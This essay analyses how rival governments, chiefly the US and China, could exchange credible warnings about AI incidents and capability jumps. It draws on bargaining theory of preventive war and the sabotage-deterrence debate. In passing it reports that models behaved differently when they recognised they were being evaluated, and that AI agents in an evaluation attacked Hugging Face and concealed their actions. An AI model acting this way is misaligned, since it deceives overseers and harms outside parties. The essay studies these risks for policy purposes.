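Agreeing on tests in advance would stop either side from choosing a flattering measure afterwards, but it would also give both governments the same blind spots. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which models often recognised that they were being evaluated, which made them less likely to act covertly. Two governments that ran the same test could therefore independently conclude that a badly behaved model was safe. They would do better to agree on several kinds of test and let each side add one of its own.

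An engineer who has helped to run a test as part of a mixed technical team does not have to take a foreign government's word for the result. There is little direct evidence on how well such teams work, because American and Russian crews watched for missiles together for only a few weeks, without a serious alarm. The Iraqi case shows that a government that suspects spies on the team may restrict it until its findings are useless. The team should therefore be small, with a fixed list of what it may see.

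Graded warnings would let a government speak early without claiming too much. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose grading loss of control from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental failure of control with large-scale harm). These levels describe how serious and widespread the behaviour is, but a warning between rivals also needs to state how confident the sender is. On the first day of a break-in, the sender might report high damage but low confidence that nobody ordered the break-in.

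The levels would also need sharper definitions, because two honest officials could easily assign different levels to the same incident. The attack on Hugging Face began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1. It was also a single incident outside the laboratory, which suggests level 2, and the agents concealed what they did, which is one of the signs of level 4.

The receiver can judge a stated confidence level only if the sender has a track record. If Washington labels ten alerts "70% likely" and about seven prove correct, Beijing will know how far to trust the label. Serious alerts would be too rare to build such a record, so it would have to come from minor ones, which is the best argument for routine, low-stakes messages. Each takes little effort to send and gives the receiver something to check. The American and Russian nuclear centres show that such traffic can survive very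 bad relations, although nobody has shown that it makes a crisis message more believable. A good record also would not expose a sender who reported minor incidents honestly for years and then lied about a serious one.

False alarms would make any such arrangement harder to maintain. Coe and Vaynman point out that as they become more frequent, a state may be punished even when it has complied, which gives it less reason to comply. A duty to correct errors would limit the damage. Each correction could be due by a fixed date and name the statement that had changed and the evidence for the change. OpenAI and METR disagreed somewhat about why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, which shows that honest first accounts can need revision. If both sides expected corrections, a revision would look less like evidence of lying. A government that sent dozens of reports and never corrected one would start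 to look suspicious.

Drills have produced some of the most useful evidence so far, mostly about what governments lack. The American participants in the exercises by Smith and colleagues wanted a quick way to tell an accident from an attack, and a response plan written beforehand. Shamir and colleagues found that international negotiations moved too slowly during their simulated crisis. But everyone in the American exercises was on the same side, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a rival's explanation.

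A joint drill could test whether a rival can tell from an alert if an incident was an accident or an ordered attack. Organisers would secretly tell the sending team which of the two its imaginary incident was, and the team would try to convince the receiving team that it was an accident either way. If the receiving team judged 10 of 20 cases correctly, it would have done no better than guessing, and the format of the alert would need work. If it judged 16 correctly, the alerts probably gave it useful information, since guessing would produce a result that good less than 1% of the time. The teams might be reluctant to show a rival how well they could lie, so university specialists could try the drill first.

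Whistleblower protection would directly address the shared-source problem. An engineer who can safely tell a regulator that her company's report is wrong gives the government a second source inside the company. She sees the same logs as her managers, so her information is not fully independent, but she does not share their reasons for playing the incident down. The protection would have to come from each country's own law and cover reports to its own authorities, since neither government is likely to protect someone who takes a secret to the other. This would help Washington check an American company's report before sending a warning, but it would help Beijing only if Washington passed on what the engineer had said.

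## Whether a believed warning would calm a rival or provoke it

A warning can make a rival government more dangerous even if the government fully believes it. A rival that suspected an attack should be calmer once it learns that an escaped AI agent was responsible, but proof of a capability jump could convince a rival that feared being overtaken that it has little time left to act.

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why sensible leaders might fail to reach one. They may not know each other's strength or resolve, and each side has reasons to lie about its own. Or they may know all the facts but not trust each other to keep a settlement. A believable warning helps with the first problem, but it doesn't make promises binding.

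### When the danger is a mistake

Before the war with Japan in 1904, Russian leaders wrongly thought that they would almost certainly win and that Japan would not dare to attack, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise, and Fearon thinks it might have revealed its strength if that could have changed Russian minds. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

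A believed report of Japan's strength might therefore have prevented the war. News that a rival is strong can make an overconfident government more careful, and the same could be true of AI. A government planning a cyberattack might drop the plan if it learned that its rival's AI could detect and stop the attack.

An accident is a simpler case, because a true explanation need not reveal much about either country's strength. But the officials who receive the explanation still have to interpret it, and they may ask an AI model for advice. When CSIS tested models on foreign policy crises, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. All three are old, and newer models may behave differently, but a government should still test its own model before using it to interpret an alert.

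### When the danger is a shift in power

Suppose a warning convinces Beijing that American AI will soon change the military balance. The numbers are invented, and the two countries' roles could be reversed. China would have a 0.5 probability of winning a war today, but only 0.2 once the new AI is in use. Everything the two countries disagree about is worth 1 in the present and w in the future. Beijing's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of this stake in both periods.

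If Beijing attacks now, it can expect

(0.5 − 0.1) × (1 + w)

Washington could try to buy peace by giving Beijing everything it wants today, which is worth 1. But it cannot bind itself for later. Once it is stronger, it needs to leave Beijing only as much as Beijing could get by fighting, which is 0.2 − 0.1. The most that Beijing can expect from waiting is therefore

1 + (0.2 − 0.1) × w

Attacking is worthwhile if the future counts for more than twice as much as the present (w > 2). A government that thinks in decades could easily give the future that much weight.

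Fearon stresses that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. In this example, Beijing might therefore fight without expecting an American attack, although neither government misunderstands anything or wants war for its own sake.

A warning can change the result just by changing what Beijing believes about its later chances:

| Beijing's believed chance of winning later | What it expects to keep later | Attacking pays if the future counts for more than |
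|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 12 times the present |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 4 times the present |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 times the present |
| 0.10 | 0 | 1.5 times the present |

Suppose Beijing gives the future five times the weight of the present. If it thinks its chance of winning a later war will be 0.45, it keeps the peace. If a true warning lowers that estimate to 0.2, it attacks. But if Beijing had wrongly put its chance at 0.1, a credible report that the real figure was 0.45 would stop it from attacking. In this example, an accurate warning provokes an attack only if the rival had been underestimating the coming shift.

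The example makes strong assumptions. It supposes that both governments agree on the odds, that the winner of a war gets its way permanently, and that the shift happens in one step. It also supposes that Beijing cares only about average gains and losses and suffers the war's damage in every later period. If Beijing suffered the damage only once, as in Fearon's model, the threshold would fall from 2 to about 1.8. In Powell (2006), the declining state makes the later offers and so keeps more of the stake. If war destroys a tenth of the stake in his version, the threshold is about 3.2.

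Powell also derives a more general rule, which compares the shift in power with what war would waste. For a state that values the future almost as much as the present, attacking pays if

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning, and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. In the example, the left side is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and the right side is 0.1. Attacking would no longer be worthwhile if war destroyed more than about 23% of the stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more.

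A state would lose much less by sabotaging a data centre than by going to war, so sabotage may be more tempting. But Powell assumes that a state can lock in its gains by fighting. If sabotage delayed the rival's AI by only a few months, most of the original problem would remain.

Historians have found preventive motives in many wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could hardly have made a believable promise to hold back in the Balkans, because once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. But German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. Fearon concludes that fear of the future made them more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the war by itself.

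*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to a race for superintelligence and treats the inability to make binding promises as the larger danger. That seems right when one side expects a decisive lead, but much less so when the other side can match an ordinary improvement within months.

### Whether openness could prevent the shift

Power shifts by itself in the worked example, as it might when one country's economy grows faster than another's. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts instead come from decisions to invest in military power. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is peace. If the rival cannot see it, a government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and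 may attack without conclusive evidence. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits that pattern.

AI partly resembles both kinds of shift. Someone has to decide to build a large data centre, and a rival that saw the construction could object then. However, better methods can bring a jump without any visible construction, and companies competing for customers make most of the decisions. To a foreign government, the result may look more like economic growth than a military programme that a president could cancel.

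Openness is therefore most likely to help if it comes early. If Washington announced that a laboratory planned to let AI systems run its research without human direction, Beijing could object while the plan could still be changed. Once the resulting model was already far ahead, an announcement would leave Beijing only the choice of accepting the new situation or trying to reverse it. This suggests attaching some triggers to plans as well as to test results, although a company would be reluctant to publish its plans, and Washington might see little reason to let Beijing object to them.

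China kept negotiating after the public news of Mythos Preview and Astra in 2026, which is mildly reassuring. But neither model gave the United States a decisive military lead, so this did not test the most dangerous case.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

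1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and they could not trust it to refrain.
2. The rivals can see a bid for such control, by spying and by watching chips, data centres and researchers.
3. They can sabotage it, with methods that range from secret interference to open cyberattacks and missile strikes.
4. Because each state expects its rivals to do this, the threat deters it from making the bid.

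The first premise has the same structure as the preventive-war problem. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleague Adam Khoja defend the premise in a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that Oscar Delaney and Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if one country began fully automated AI research and its progress suddenly accelerated. Both sides have a point, because a lead of a few months is worth little unless AI progresses much faster than it ordinarily does.

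### What rivals can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold concentrates on the second premise. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. They might also miss a new method that needed few chips. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Spying could help, but the country being spied on could not easily tell whether the spies wanted to monitor its progress or steal its methods.

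Uncertainty could also make each side want to strike first. Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot safely turn their backs. No peaceful arrangement enforces itself if

p_first − p_second > c_A + c_B

Peace breaks down when attacking first instead of defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined cost of fighting. If striking first raised the chance from 0.4 to 0.6, costs of 0.15 each would be enough to keep the peace, but costs of 0.05 each would not. This is why low-cost, secret sabotage is worrying. Fearon doubts, however, that first-strike advantages large enough to rule out peace explain many real wars. Even the European leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace with the same military technology.

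Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work with poor information, which their second premise requires.

### Where the threshold lies

A threat to attack also needs a threshold that would trigger it, and the main proposal is fully autonomous AI research. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this is very late to react and that the research might then move too fast for a rival to respond. A state could also approach the threshold in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic makes this second worry more concrete, because it attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI while people were still directing the research.

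Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from autonomous research to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival might not notice that a laboratory had stopped supervising the AI systems doing its research.

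Better inspections could help with both the evidence and the threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage over a threshold it could not yet monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could begin with spying and deliberately vague thresholds, then move to verification. This might work, but the first stage would be the most dangerous, because states would be threatening attacks when their information was worst.

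### Whether sabotage would deter

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. If a rival tampered with a model, its developer could return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In crisis simulations he has seen, American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's AI projects without halting them, though he admits the sample is small. If attacks on AI projects only cause delay, a government might threaten targets outside the AI industry, which would be far more likely to start a war.

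Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) as arguing, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state loses its AI programme if it obeys the threat and loses at most the same thing if it defies it, so it may as well carry on and hope the threat is not carried out. This objection is strong if obeying means giving up all advanced AI. It is weaker if the state has to give up only autonomous research and can keep its ordinary models, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

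They add that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Small attacks would show how seriously a rival took the matter and give the developer a chance to back down before anything worse happened. The developer would also have to divert money from research to protection. But a developer that wrongly blamed an early attack on criminals would not recognise the warning, and one that did recognise it might retaliate.

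Hendrycks and Khoja reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They regard the bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence. If either government adopted this policy, it could treat an honest notice of a capability jump as a reason to attack and use a register of data centres to choose targets. A government that expected this would have good reason to send its notices late or not at all.

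### What should accompany the warning

A notice of a capability jump would be safer if it came with a concession that improved the rival's prospects. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, because doing so can save it from attack. Similarly, European powers that gained territory used to allow their rivals compensating gains.

**Reassurance** is the least demanding option. In the worked example a promise is worthless, because both sides already know that Washington will use its strength. In reality Beijing would be unsure what Washington wanted, and might learn something from its cooperative behaviour. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds to a rising one with limited containment short of war. A hostile rising state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes more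 believable, which can avert a preventive war even when the power shift is large. The lagging country could therefore keep building its own defences while taking the other's reassurances seriously.

Delay would give the two governments time to talk. Washington could promise to keep a new model out of military use for six months, if Beijing had some way to check. When the six months ended, China would face the same calculation as before, unless it had caught up or the two governments had agreed on something else. Six months could be long enough to matter, since the best open Chinese models lag behind closed ones at hacking by roughly that much. A notice could also estimate how long the lead would last, because a temporary advantage is less frightening than a permanent one.

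Shared access would do more, because Chinese hospitals and power companies could use the new model under supervision to repair their own software, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos Preview. If better defences raised China's later chance in the example from 0.2 to 0.35, attacking would be worthwhile only if China valued the future more than four times as much as the present. Washington would worry, with some reason, that China would use the same model to find flaws in American systems.

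Limits on military use or on autonomous research could keep the later chance at 0.45, which would raise the threshold to twelve times the present level. But these limits would need the inspections and measuring devices that are least ready for use.

A country can also act alone to make itself harder to defeat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to counter the belief that whoever first builds a general AI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable and discourages states from protecting them in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Resilience seems to suit a shared warning system better, because a government that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has more time to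 check whether the breakthrough is real.

The most effective additions are the hardest for the two governments to accept. Washington is unlikely to share the gains from a new model while it is trying to keep its lead, and Beijing rejects calls to slow down. For now, the two could probably reassure each other, add some protection to their own networks and perhaps accept a short delay in an emergency.

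The governments would therefore be sensible to start with alerts about accidents and leave compulsory notices of capability jumps until they have agreed on what would accompany those notices. An alert about an escaped agent may itself reveal a capability jump, but Washington should send the alert anyway, because Beijing would already have seen what the agent could do. Without an explanation, Beijing might also conclude that someone had sent the agent deliberately.
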